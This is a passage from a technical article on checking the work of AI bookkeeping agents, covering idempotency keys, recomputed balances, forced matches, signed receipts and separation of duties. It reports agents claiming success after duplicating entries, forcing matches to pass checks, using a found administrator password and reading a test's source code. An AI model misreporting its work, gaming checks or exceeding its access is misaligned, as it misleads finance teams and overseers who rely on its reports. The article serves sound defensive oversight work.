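| The agent sends it again | Success | 19,420.00 | 580.00 | 10,000.00 credit |

The books now overstate cash by 9,710.00. They also overstate fees by 290.00, which lowers profit by the same amount. Both entries balance, and the agent has a genuine success code for the second one.

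The bank reconciliation may not expose the mistake immediately. It shows 9,710.00 in the books but not at the bank, dated the last day of June, which looks just like a deposit in transit. If an agent lists it as one, the June reconciliation will seem to explain every difference. The credit balance in the clearing account reveals the mistake sooner.

A developer on Xero's feature-request page *Idempotent requests* complains of having to explain to customers why network problems had created duplicate invoices. The second request may be invisible to the agent, because many software libraries repeat failed requests automatically. In Li's tests, adding these automatic retries lowered the share of tasks completed without a duplicate from 72% to 50%.

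The agent's report is also little help in finding these duplicates. In Li's main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something. In 80% of those runs, they also listed no uncertain actions, although the final report had a field for them.

### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent, but adding a journal entry isn't. An idempotency key makes operations that aren't idempotent safe to repeat. The sender attaches the same identifier to every attempt, and the receiving software performs the operation only the first time.

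Intuit's *Basic ID and field definitions for the QuickBooks Online Accounting API* gives an example of a repeated write. An application sends an invoice with request ID 4957 and loses its connection before the response arrives. It sends the same request again, and QuickBooks recognises the ID and returns the original response. Without the ID, QuickBooks would create a second invoice. The network can't detect such duplicates, as Saltzer and colleagues explained decades earlier, because it handles an application's retry as a new message.

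Li tested how much keys help by giving the same agents a version of the services in which every action that needed a key accepted one. The duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key while the first request was still running created a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end.

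Models can also pick the wrong key. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one for the same operation. When the invalid key was labelled "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions. When it was labelled "Alternative key string", Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40. Two other GPT-5.6 models always chose correctly. These were single decisions on four software-engineering tasks, so the rates may not carry over to bookkeeping. The program that sends the request can easily avoid the problem by creating the key, storing it and attaching it to every attempt without involving the model.

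Keys also expire. Under Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the payment processor may delete keys after 24 hours in version 1 of its interface, and it treats a request that reuses a deleted key as new. For journal entries in DualEntry, an accounting system, the limit is 48 hours, according to its *idempotency and write validation* documentation. Retrying Friday's request on Monday could therefore post a second entry even with the right key. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises customers to stop retrying an unresolved request after 24 hours, whether with the old key or a new one, and to find out what happened.

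An idempotency key prevents a repeated effect, but it doesn't show whether the first effect was complete or even occurred. Stripe treats the result of a request that returns a 500 error as indeterminate, because the operation may have changed something before the error. In version 1 of its API, retrying with the same key returns the saved error, even if Stripe has since completed the operation, so the customer has to look up the payment or other object to learn the outcome. A key also can't stop a colleague from repeating the agent's payout by hand, because that entry won't have the agent's key.

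### Checking before retrying

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues combined keys with a rule called verify-before-retry. After an ambiguous response, a wrapper (a layer of software between the agent and its tools) checks the postcondition and repeats the action only if the check returns false. Their August 2026 paper compared an agent that had this wrapper with one that simply retried. Both agents used Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. In one simulated task they recorded an invoice, and in the other they activated a customer's account and sent a welcome email message. The comparison had 300 runs, with 25 for each combination of task, fault level and method. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent repeated an action. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the wrapper had no effect.

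| Task | Faults | Simple retry | With wrapper | p-value |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 0.0502 |
| Customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 0.0622 |
| Customer | High | 72% | 20% | 0.0005 |
| Invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 0.0040 |
| Invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 0.0157 |
| Invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 0.0002 |

The paper's text calls the reduction significant in all tested settings, but the two smallest customer reductions narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold. Three of the six reductions would pass a threshold adjusted for six comparisons (5% divided by six, or about 0.8%). All six comparisons show a reduction, and the two reductions at high fault levels are large, so the wrapper very probably helped in this simulation.

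It is less clear how much verify-before-retry would help elsewhere, because the comparison was with an unusually careless agent, which was told to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. When Li added verify-before-retry to four models that were free to check for themselves, the share of tasks completed without a duplicate hardly changed. It fell from 79% to 78% for GPT-6 Sol and from 74% to 73% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5, and rose from 59% to 62% for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. The stronger models were already checking before they retried, and many of their remaining duplicates came from requests that were still running, which the wrapper couldn't detect either.

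A safety layer can also make an agent less careful. Li tested a larger wrapper that told the agent the wrapper would verify before any identical retry. In runs with a request still in progress, GPT-6 Sol asked the human operator for help 3% of the time with this wrapper, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues also ran an experiment to see which part of their method mattered. On the customer task with medium faults, they compared simple retrying, checking and then retrying, and checking without retrying, which reported a failure whenever it couldn't confirm the action. Checking without retrying completed about 80% of tasks, with duplicates in 20%, compared with 72% and 28% for checking and then retrying, and 58% and 42% for simple retrying. The difference between the two checking methods is small and could be due to chance, but there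 is no sign that the automatic retry helped. For a payout that a person can resolve in a few minutes, a finance team could reasonably have the agent check once and refer anything unconfirmed.

### A corrected procedure

The published algorithm's most important weakness for bookkeeping is that it checks the records only after an ambiguous response. If the software returns "success", the algorithm returns "success" too and never reads the ledger. It would miss a draft awaiting approval, a request stuck in a queue or an invoice with half its fields. The paper's own description of partial success includes a service that returns a success code after completing only part of the work.

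The algorithm can also report failure when the action succeeded. If every check returns "unknown", it eventually returns "failure". The printed version also returns "failure" when the final permitted retry works, because it ends before reading the result. The experiments allowed only one retry per action, so the printed version would return "failure" after every retry.

The other serious problem is the key, which the algorithm computes as a hash (a short code computed from data) of the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a "timestamp bucket", the period in which the request falls. Retries within one run can share a key. But if the job restarts an hour later, or a different agent takes over, the program will compute a new key and the accounting software will treat the retry as a new entry. Rewording the description has the same effect because it changes the contents.

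The opposite error can occur when a company needs to make two legitimate payments of 500.00 to the same supplier within one time bucket. If their contents are otherwise identical, both get the same key, so the software treats the second as a retry and doesn't make it.

A better key is derived from whatever uniquely identifies the transaction in the business. Stripe suggests using an object such as a shopping cart. For the June payout, the key can come from the processor's payout identifier. The version below uses that identifier and reads the ledger before the first request and after every request.

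```
function record_payout(payout):
    key = "Shop Ltd / record payout / " + payout.id      # e.g. PO-0630
    job = load_or_create(key, expected_entry(payout))   # saved before sending

    loop:
        found = read_ledger(payout.id)       # current data, drafts included

        if found.ok and postcondition_holds(found):
            return "recorded"                           # TRUE
        if found.ok and found.count > 0:
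            return exception("entry needs repair")      # FALSE

        # UNKNOWN: the query failed or shows no entry
        if job.rejected or now >= job.stop_at:
            return exception("outcome not confirmed")
        if found.ok:
            response = post(job.entry, key)  # same entry and key every time
            job.rejected = is_definite_rejection(response)
        wait(next_interval)
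```

The procedure checks the ledger after either a success code or a timeout, and returns "recorded" only if it finds the correct entry there. If a colleague has already posted the payout correctly, the first query finds the entry and the agent sends nothing. If an entry exists but is wrong, partial, duplicated or still a draft, the procedure stops, because posting another would make the repair harder. This assumes that the software saves all lines of an entry together. If it doesn't, the program should wait briefly before calling an incomplete entry false.

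The company should calculate `stop_at` from the time of the first request, set it well before the key expires, and save it with the job. A program that restarts on Monday will then find that Friday's request has passed its limit and refer it to a person. The program also has to save the key before sending anything, or a crash could lose it.

Two payouts of 9,710.00 on the same day still get different keys because their identifiers differ. If an accountant reverses a wrong entry and wants the agent to post a replacement, reusing the old key would only return the old response, so the accountant should authorise a new key, such as the old one with "correction 1" added. The postcondition must also allow for the reversed entry.

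If the accounting system doesn't accept keys, the program should send the entry once and keep checking the ledger. It can send the entry again only after the software confirms that the original request ended without posting anything, or after a known processing limit and the query delay have both passed. Otherwise, it should mark the payout as unknown and pass it to a person. Even when the system accepts keys, the payout could be posted twice if a colleague enters it by hand between the program's query and its request, unless the software refuses a second entry with the same payout identifier. The query after the request will find both entries, but someone will have to reverse one.

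## Recomputing balances and finding forced matches

The payout procedure checks one entry at a time. An agent that closes the books also reports balances, such as what remains in the clearing account on 30 June, and each balance depends on every entry in its account. A program can check such a figure by recomputing it. For an account that normally has a debit balance, the formula is:

closing balance = opening balance + debits − credits

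The program takes the opening balance from the closed May books, applies every June entry and compares the result with the balance in the agent's report. Suppose the agent debits cash 9,710.00, credits the clearing account 9,710.00, omits the fee and reports that the clearing account is back to zero. The recomputed balance is 0.00 + 10,000.00 − 9,710.00 = 290.00, so the report is wrong.

The entries have to come from the ledger, because using a list from the agent would test only whether the agent's figures agree with each other. The program should also compare its result with the balance the accounting software displays. A difference usually means the query missed some entries or somebody changed the May books after they were closed.

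### Right entries, wrong totals

Recomputing is worthwhile because language models can write correct entries and then add them up wrongly. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures both steps on 710 synthetic sets of business records. Each set contains one business's opening balances and documents such as invoices, bank statements and contracts. The researchers wrote the business scenarios and accounting rules, and a program combined them and computed the correct answers. The model has to write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each one and report the final balance sheet, which lists what the business owns, what it owes and what is left for the owners. In 230 of the sets, the documents contradict each other, and the model should report the contradiction instead of producing a balance sheet.

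For the other 480 sets, Tumpati and colleagues calculated two scores. The reported score is the share of sets in which the model's own balance sheet is correct to within a cent. For the recomputed score, ordinary software applies the model's entries to the opening balances and checks the resulting balance sheet.

| Model | Reported | Recomputed | Entries written, as a share of those expected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
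| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |

GPT-5 had the best reported score, but more than half of its balance sheets were still wrong. DeepSeek Chat had the largest gap between the two scores. In at least 40% of the sets, its entries added up to the right balance sheet, but it reported a wrong one. Software that added up the entries would have corrected all of those cases.

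But a small gap doesn't mean the bookkeeping is good, because recomputing balances can't reveal missing entries. Grok-4.3 wrote only 40% as many entries as the records required, so its balance sheets often agreed with an incomplete set of entries.

The gap may not be the same size for current agents. Tumpati and colleagues ran GPT-5 at a low level of reasoning and the other five models with none, and adding up dozens of entries without writing out the steps is hard. Newer models that reason at length or run code may do much better. But recomputing a balance takes almost no effort, and a company would have to do it anyway to find out whether its agent's totals are right.

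The recomputed score also doesn't measure whether the documents support the entries. In a smaller test with 143 sets, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries that had the right accounts and amount. Firmer instructions to cite the right ones lowered that rate by only 1.4 percentage points. Removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4 points, so much of the error came from choosing among similar documents. In a real company, an entry with the wrong invoice attached can leave every balance correct, but nobody can use that invoice to confirm what the payment was for.

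### Showing the agent the difference

Tumpati and colleagues also tried giving the model the result of the recomputation and one chance to revise its answer. A message might say the model had submitted current assets of $48,500 while its own entries added up to $51,300. The message didn't contain the correct answer. Reported accuracy rose by 30 to 33 points for Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5, the three models they tested this way. In 45 sets, Gemini's entries had been right but its balance sheet wrong. One revision fixed 84% of these, compared with 29% when software picked the best of three new attempts.

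However, the feedback also made the models worse at detecting contradictory documents. In one contradictory set, a business charges a customer no sales tax because of an expired exemption certificate. The model should report the conflict and stop. With feedback, the share of contradictions that the models identified correctly fell by 13 points for Gemini, 17 for Qwen and 52 for Claude Haiku. The test had only 23 contradictory sets, so the drops amount to 3, 4 and 12 sets, and Gemini's could be due to chance. A second round of feedback raised Gemini's gain in accuracy from 32.5 to 35.8 points but increased its loss in detection from 13 to 22 points.

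Tumpati and colleagues suggest that the feedback pushes a model to reconcile the figures when it should be checking whether the documents can be reconciled at all. A finance team can avoid this trade-off by using the balance the program has already recomputed and treating the difference as an exception. If the team instead tells the agent to make two numbers agree, the agent may choose whichever entry removes the difference.

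### Checking a finished statement

Sometimes a checker has only the finished financial statements and no entries to replay. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested whether language models can find a wrong number in that situation. Panda took the statements of 43 large American companies from their regulatory filings and altered one figure at a time, mostly by between 0.5% and 20%. The main test had 105 cases, 43 unaltered and 62 with an error, and the prompt gave the models a checklist of relationships to examine.

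In nine of the fourteen complete runs, the model flagged 95 to 100% of the unaltered statements as wrong. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged all of them. A checker that flags every statement finds every error and is right in 59% of these cases, but it doesn't help a finance team tell which statements are wrong.

The models' arithmetic was usually correct. Of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, 39 described real differences that weren't errors. For Cisco, it added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then flagged the mismatch with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion was in assets that the simplified statement didn't list. Panda's checklist may have contributed to this mistake by presenting some subtotals as if the listed items were all they included, so a different prompt could lower the false-alarm rates.

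Claude Sonnet 4, one of the older models in the test, classified all 105 cases correctly. But some altered figures had decimals in statements that otherwise used whole millions, such as 534.66 where the original was 532. When Panda rounded the altered figures, the model found 79% of the errors and again raised no false alarms. Because the test included only 43 unaltered statements, the model's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%.

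An ordinary program that checked 15 accounting relationships also raised no false alarms, but it missed 47% of the errors in the full collection of nearly 2,000 cases. It found every error in the links between statements but only 14% of the errors in comparisons between years. When extended to 30 relationships, the program caught every error but also flagged every correct statement, because some of the added rules relied on line items that the statements left out.

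The general ledger has those missing details, so a program that recomputes balances from it doesn't have to guess what makes up a total. A language model may still help with the explanation, although *AuditBench*, a 2025 benchmark, found that models struggled to explain the errors they detected.

### A forced match in the clearing account

Recomputing a balance shows whether it follows from the entries, but doesn't reveal a wrong entry or a wrong pairing that still produces the expected balance. Accountants call it a forced match when someone pairs two items, or posts a balancing entry, only because the amounts agree.

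Suppose the company refunded a customer 290.00 on 30 June, and the processor will deduct the refund from the July payout. The refund appears as a credit in the clearing account. The agent then records the June payout without the fee, crediting the clearing account only 9,710.00, which leaves 290.00 of the June sales open. The agent sees that the refund is for the same amount, matches it to the open sales and reports the account as reconciled.

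| Account at 30 June | Correct books | After the forced match |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cash | 9,710.00 | 9,710.00 |
| Processing fees | 290.00 | 0.00 |
| Clearing account | 290.00 credit | 0.00 |

The recomputed balance of the clearing account is 0.00 + 10,000.00 − 290.00 − 9,710.00 = 0.00, which agrees with both the ledger and the agent's report. Cash agrees with the bank. But zero is the wrong balance in this case. The fee is missing and profit is 290.00 too high, yet a reviewer who expects a clearing account to return to zero would be reassured.

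The error returns in July. If the company sells 8,000.00, the processor deducts 232.00 in fees and the 290.00 refund and pays out 7,478.00. The correct July entry credits the clearing account 7,710.00 and should bring it to zero. But because the agent has already used the refund, 290.00 of the July sales stays open. An accountant looking only at July would find nothing wrong with the entry. An agent might find another 290.00 item to match and postpone the problem again.

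The full payout test would reject the June entry because the fee line is missing. But many month-end items have no such test, and an agent often has to work out which ones belong together. When nothing else connects them, it may match them on amount alone.

### Why agreeing amounts are weak evidence

An exact match between amounts can be a coincidence, because the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of open items. An account with 30 open items has 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible subsets. If the items add up to 150,000.00, each subset's total is one of about 15 million cent values between zero and 150,000.00, so on average about 72 subsets share each value. An agent that searches for items adding up to a given deposit could therefore find dozens of exact matches, of which at most one would be right.

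The average is misleading for small totals because most subsets have totals near the middle of the range. Suppose the 30 amounts are spread evenly between zero and 10,000.00. A total near 75,000.00 then has about 270 matching subsets. For a total of 9,710.00, the expected number of coincidental matches is about 0.02, so an exact match is much better evidence. But if the agent accepts any total within 1.00 of that amount, the expected number rises to about four.

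These calculations treat the amounts as random, but real amounts repeat. A shop that sells a product for 290.00 will have many sales and refunds of that amount, so even a match between two single items can easily be wrong. In the payout example, the correct repair, a debit to fees and a credit to the clearing account, is also for 290.00, so a checker can't tell it from the forced match by the amount alone.

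### Agents that close the books

Forced matching was already a problem in *AccountingBench*, which the New York company Penrose published in July 2025. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes how Penrose had popular models close one year of books for a real software subscription business and compared their work with a human accountant's. Penrose reported that the models did well in the early months but that their errors accumulated, which happens easily because each month's closing balance is the next month's opening balance. It also reported that models used unrelated transactions to get past its checks. Penrose develops AI for accounting, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and the models it tested are now several generations old.

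Newer models still struggle with hard accounting tasks. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks from the month-end close of ten simulated companies. Accountants wrote the tasks and an average of nearly 14 grading criteria for each. Claude Fable 5 had the best score, meeting 56.4% of the criteria overall and 59.4% on reconciliation tasks. The models were also inconsistent. Each attempted every task eight times, and none completed more than 2.6% of the tasks correctly all eight times. For 93 of the 160 tasks, no model produced a full solution in any attempt.

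These scores probably understate how well the models would do on routine bookkeeping, because Benchek and colleagues chose the hardest material from a pool of 599 tasks. They also removed 24 tasks in which the agent should have refused or asked for more information. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often an agent would avoid a forced match by leaving an item open when evidence is missing.

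One of the benchmark's published examples is falsely reassuring in the same way as the payout. The task was to reconcile a law firm's list of costs it had advanced to clients with its general ledger. Both balances were 0.00, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 concluded that the ledger needed no adjustment. But the firm had wrongly recorded 23,500.00 of contract lawyers' fees as an expense instead of an asset, so the amount was missing from both balances. The model had found the bills but hadn't opened the document that determined how to treat them. Recomputing either balance would also have given zero.

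Most of the failures that Benchek and colleagues classified for the three best models came from faulty reasoning, and none came from misusing a tool. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written authorization and released $15,000 of restricted money. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* adds that a model might find a discrepancy early and then omit it from the final entry or contradict it.

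Mercor, which licenses datasets for training AI, built the benchmark with Ramp, a finance-software company, so both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. The top score on Mercor's later leaderboard, *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, is 71.5%. That leaderboard uses a revised set of 100 tasks, so the increase from 56.4% could reflect better models, different tasks or both.

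Scores also vary widely between benchmarks. Claude Fable 5 reached 83.2% in DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026), just behind Grok 4.5 at 84.2%. DualEntry, which sells accounting software, ran the test itself. Among more recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 has 59 points and GPT-6 Astra has 57 in Artificial Analysis' *Finance & Accounting Index*. That index is a composite, so its points don't measure the share of entries that would be wrong in a company's books. A company can't use any of these scores to predict how many forced matches to expect.

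### Finding forced matches

A company can look for forced matches by copying the ledger, undoing the agent's matches in the copy and having a program match the items again without using amounts. The program pairs items that share a payout identifier, an invoice number or some other reference. Any pair the agent made that the program can't reproduce goes on a list for review. In the payout example, the refund belongs to the July payout and the open 290.00 belongs to June, so the pair would be on the list.

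Another sign of a forced match is an entry for exactly the amount that was missing just before the agent posted it. The program can find these entries by recomputing the balance at each step and comparing the remaining difference with the next entry. Many will be legitimate, like a correct entry for a forgotten fee, so a reviewer has to look at the documents before deciding. An entry to a general account such as "miscellaneous expense" deserves particular attention because almost any amount can go there.

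### Preventing them

The best defence is to require matched items to share an identifier that comes from outside the agent's work. The processor's file lists the sales, refunds and fees that make up each payout, and the program can store the payout's identifier on every matching line in the ledger. It then groups items by identifier before checking that the amounts agree, so items can't be matched on their amounts alone. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the identifiers, or it could make the refund fit by changing its identifier. Where items have no identifier, the agent can suggest a match for a person to approve.

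The program should also add up everything the agent has matched against each item and reject any match that would take the total above the item's amount. A refund of 290.00 could close one gap of 290.00 or two gaps of 145.00, but not two of 290.00. This rule doesn't stop the first wrong match, but when the July payout arrives, the program will find that the refund is already in use and raise an exception.

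Each adjustment should have a supporting document. In a reconciliation task from *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of simulated office work, the agent has to examine customer deposits, card clearing and supplier credits. It must explain the differences and identify the evidence someone would need before making an adjustment or closing the period. This gives the agent an acceptable way to finish without forcing a match. For the payout, it could report that 290.00 remains open and that the processor's fee statement is missing.

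A citation isn't enough, since Gemini 3 Flash often cited the wrong document. The program can check that the document exists and that its date, reference, customer and amount agree with the entry. It can't easily judge whether a director's report counts as a donor's permission, so an accountant should review entries that depend on someone's authority.

Companies usually let staff write off small differences because investigating a few cents costs more than it saves. An agent needs strict limits on these write-offs. A limit of 5.00 per write-off would stop it from writing off the missing 290.00 all at once, but it could still remove the full amount with 58 write-offs of 5.00. The company should also limit the total for each payout and each month, and make the agent post write-offs to a separate account where they are easy to see.

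An ageing report, which sorts open items by how long they have been open, helps to find errors that get past these rules. If the processor normally pays within a few days, an item still in the clearing account after a month needs an explanation. The report should use the date of the original transaction. In the payout example, though, the forced match closes an old June item and leaves a newer July one open, and an agent that repeats this every month could keep the account looking up to date indefinitely. Only undoing the match would reveal the original age of the difference.

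Finally, the company needs checks that the agent can't satisfy by choosing entries. The processor's June file shows fees of 290.00, while the fees account after the forced match shows 0.00. Pairing other items in the clearing account won't remove that difference. The agent could still debit fees 290.00 and credit revenue to make the fee total agree, but revenue would then differ from the 10,000.00 of sales in the processor's file. Fixed totals for sales, refunds, fees and payouts leave fewer accounts where an offsetting error can go unnoticed. The program must get those totals directly from the processor, because an agent that supplies the file could change the totals to match its entries.

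## Independent readers and independent records

Fetching the totals straight from the processor makes a check independent in two ways. Someone or something other than the agent reads the record, and the record comes from a party the agent can't influence.

A check can have an independent reader without an independent record, or the reverse. A program that queries the general ledger with its own login is an independent reader, but the agent wrote the entries the program reads. When the agent opens the bank's website, the record is independent, but the finance team has only the agent's report of what was there.

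### What each kind of evidence can catch

The table lists six kinds of evidence about the June payout, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | An error it can catch | An error that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | A failure that the agent admits | Any false claim of success |
| The tool response | An error message that the agent left out | A draft for which the software returned a journal number |
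| A signed receipt | A response that the agent made up or altered | An entry that someone reversed after the software signed the receipt |
| The agent's re-read of the ledger | A missing line that the agent notices and reports | A draft that the agent sees but reports as posted |
| A separate program's read with its own read-only login | Any difference between the agent's report and the ledger | A well-formed entry for money that never reached the bank |
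| A record kept by the bank or processor | Money that never arrived | On the bank's side, a fee charged to the wrong account |

The order is only rough. A bank statement is the strongest evidence that 9,710.00 arrived, but the fee doesn't appear on it, so it can't show which account the company charged the fee to. A program that reads the ledger would find the misplaced fee but miss the deposit that never arrived, so a finance team needs both the program and the bank statement.

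The signed receipt and the agent's re-read are also hard to rank. Nobody can alter a receipt without invalidating its signature, but it records only the moment of the write. A re-read shows the ledger as it is now, but the finance team gets the result through the agent. An agent could read "draft" and still report the payout as posted, as GPT-6 Astra reported success in the robot experiments after noticing the fallen chess knight.

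### Signed receipts

A signed receipt is a tool response that carries a code only the holder of a secret key can produce. If anyone changes a signed field, the code no longer matches. How far a receipt can be trusted depends mostly on who holds the key.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a design in which the agent's runtime, the software that carries out the model's tool calls, holds the signing key. After each call, the runtime signs a receipt containing the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. The model can't reach the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that never happened. The receipt also has a field for the number of results, but the published signature formula leaves that field out, so a checker should recount the results from the stored output.

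Runtime receipts protect a company against a mistaken model, but not against the agent's operator. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, objects that the operator controls the runtime, so an operator who wants to rewrite the history can sign anything. This may not matter to a finance team that runs its own agent and trusts its IT staff, but it matters a great deal to an outside auditor or to a client whose bookkeeping firm uses agents.

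Figuera's own protocol, Sello, gives the key to the service that receives the call, which for the June payout would be the accounting software. The service checks the agent's authorisation, posts or refuses the entry, and writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time and the two hashes. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it, and sends it to a public log whose past entries nobody can change unnoticed. On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds, excluding the network time to reach a public log. The obstacle is motive rather than computing time, since services have no particular reason to issue such receipts. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

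*How Do You Keep Agents From Lying?*, from wshoffner.dev, describes a small trial in which a developer sent 78 agents to find and use a text-formatting service on his company's website. The service signed every successful response, and the signed responses served as receipts. To count as a success, a run needed a receipt with a valid signature that no other run had used and a time within that round of the experiment. All 53 claimed successes passed. One of those agents had supplied a log with a single request, although the task needed at least two, so grading by the log would have rejected a real success. The receipts caught fewer fabrications than the developer expected, because most agents that failed admitted it.

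However, a receipt can't settle a claim of failure. In one round of the trial, five of eight agents reported that the website had no such service, when it was running at an address they hadn't tried. A bookkeeping agent that reports "no entry for this payout" has no receipt to show whether that is true. An agent whose request succeeded but whose response got lost has no receipt either, and this situation leads to a double posting.

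Receipts also can't show that the set is complete. In Figuera's example, a log operator returns ten receipts when twenty exist. All ten pass every cryptographic check, and the owner can't tell that the others are missing. To find out whether the agent posted the payout once or twice, someone still has to count the entries in the ledger. A service that colludes with the operator can also sign a false receipt, so Figuera wants several unconnected services to witness the same piece of work.

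### A separate way into the ledger

A read is independent only if the agent supplies neither the path, nor the credentials, nor the logic. Each of these can fail separately.

The path fails when the checker accepts an export or a screenshot from the agent. The checker should query the ledger itself.

The checker should have its own login. If it shares the agent's, it can see only what the agent can see, and the audit log won't show which of them did what. The checker's login should be read-only, so that a faulty checker can't damage the books, and its password should be stored where the agent can't find it. In the database experiments, agents found an administrator's password and used it. The login also needs enough access. If it covers only posted entries, the checker will miss a duplicate draft, and if it covers only one legal entity, the checker will miss a payout that the agent posted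 to another. An administrator can test for gaps in access by comparing the number of entries visible to the login with the number in the system.

The logic fails when the agent chooses what the check looks for. A simple example is a check that searches for the agent's journal number. A harder case is when a company asks an AI model to write the checking program, because the entry and the program can then contain the same misunderstanding about fees.

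The location of the check also matters. In an early version of the website trial, an agent meant to test the public site from outside found the hidden address by reading the experiment's source code on the same machine. The developer then ran every agent from an empty folder. A posting agent that can read the payout test could learn which fields it covers, and one that can edit the test could make any entry pass.

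### Separation of duties

Separation of duties is an old accounting rule that the same party shouldn't both do the work and check it. It divides a transaction so that nobody can make a mistake, or steal, and then hide it. Traditionally, different people authorise a transaction, record it, hold the money and reconcile the records. A clerk who both pays suppliers and reconciles the bank account can pay himself and then mark the payment as reconciled.

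An agent that can both post entries and mark them as reconciled is in the clerk's position, and it can do the same damage without any dishonest purpose. It might post the June payout before the money arrives, then mark the cash line as matched to clear the item from its list. If the deposit never comes, nobody will be looking for it. In accounting systems that let users import bank statement lines from a file or type them in, the agent could also create the line that its entry then matches, so that both sides of the comparison would be its own work.

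The remedy is to take the permissions away. An instruction such as "do not reconcile entries you have posted" relies on the agent to follow it, whereas a login that can't mark items as reconciled works even when the agent is confused. One possible division looks like this:

| Role | Can do | Can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Posting agent | Read the processor's file and prepare entries | Approve entries, import bank lines or mark items as reconciled |
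| Checking program | Read the ledger, the bank and the processor, and store its results outside the ledger | Create or change entries |
| Accountant | Approve entries, resolve exceptions and sign off the reconciliation | Approve an entry that he or she prepared |
| Administrator | Manage logins | Post or approve entries |

A company might instead give the reconciliation to a second agent with its own login. The agents would then have separate permissions, but their judgement would be only partly independent, since different models tend to make the same mistakes. Dividing work between two employees is effective partly because the second would risk losing a job or going to prison by covering for the first, a risk that two copies of one model don't face. Where the rules can be written down, a short program that applies them is a better choice than a second agent.

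Small companies have always struggled with this control because it takes several people, and a business with one bookkeeper has nobody to share the duties with. Software permissions cost much less than staff, so such a company can at least stop the agent from signing off its own work. The owner can also open the bank statement before the bookkeeper sees it, as accountants have long advised.

### What auditors count as reliable evidence

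External auditors have the same problem on a larger scale, because most of the records they examine come from the company being audited. Auditing standards don't bind finance teams, but their reasoning still applies.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of companies listed in the United States. Under its standard *AS 1105*, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. Reliability therefore depends on both where the record comes from and who reads it.

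Two other rules in the same standard are relevant to AI agents. The first is that asking company personnel is never enough by itself to support a conclusion, and by the same reasoning neither is an agent's report on its own work. The second is that more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality, so having five AI reviewers read the same transcript doesn't make up for a poor transcript.

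The newest paragraph, .10A, covers electronic records that a company received from outside and then gave to the auditor, such as a bank file on the company's own server. The auditor has to understand where the file came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. The auditor must also test whether the company changed the file, or test the controls that would prevent a change. The processor's June file becomes this kind of record once the agent downloads it. A checking program can serve the rule's purpose by fetching its own copy from the processor and comparing the two.

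Many countries outside the United States use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). ISA 500 covers audit evidence generally, and ISA 505 covers confirmations from third parties. New Zealand's version, XRB's *ISA (NZ) 505* (2011), reproduces the international text and repeats ISA 500's general rules, which also favor independent sources and direct evidence. The dates in the table come from the PCAOB and the handbook of the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC, 2010).

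| Standard | Subject | Current version applies to |
|---|---|---|
| AS 1105 | Audit evidence | Fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, for the latest amendments |
| AS 2310 | Confirmations | Fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025 |
| ISA 500 | Audit evidence | Periods beginning on or after 15 December 2009, with later amendments |
| ISA 505 | External confirmations | Periods beginning on or after 15 December 2009, with later amendments |

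Paragraph .10A first applies to the 2026 accounts for a company whose year ends in December, as PCAOB (2025) confirmed when it issued guidance on the paragraph.

The international standards are being revised. The IAASB issued a draft revision of ISA 500 in August 2026, with comments open until 15 December, and expects to consult on ISA 505 from February 2027 if it approves the draft, according to its *Latest On Our Projects* (2026). It plans to issue the final texts in the last quarter of 2027 and the first quarter of 2028, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026). The drafts address the growing use of technology by companies and auditors. The 2009 versions apply until the new ones are final.

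### Why a confirmation must travel directly

A confirmation is a written reply from a third party, such as a bank, to an auditor who has asked what the third party holds for the company. Its value as evidence depends on who carries the request and the reply. If the company carries both, the auditor has to trust the company about what the bank said.

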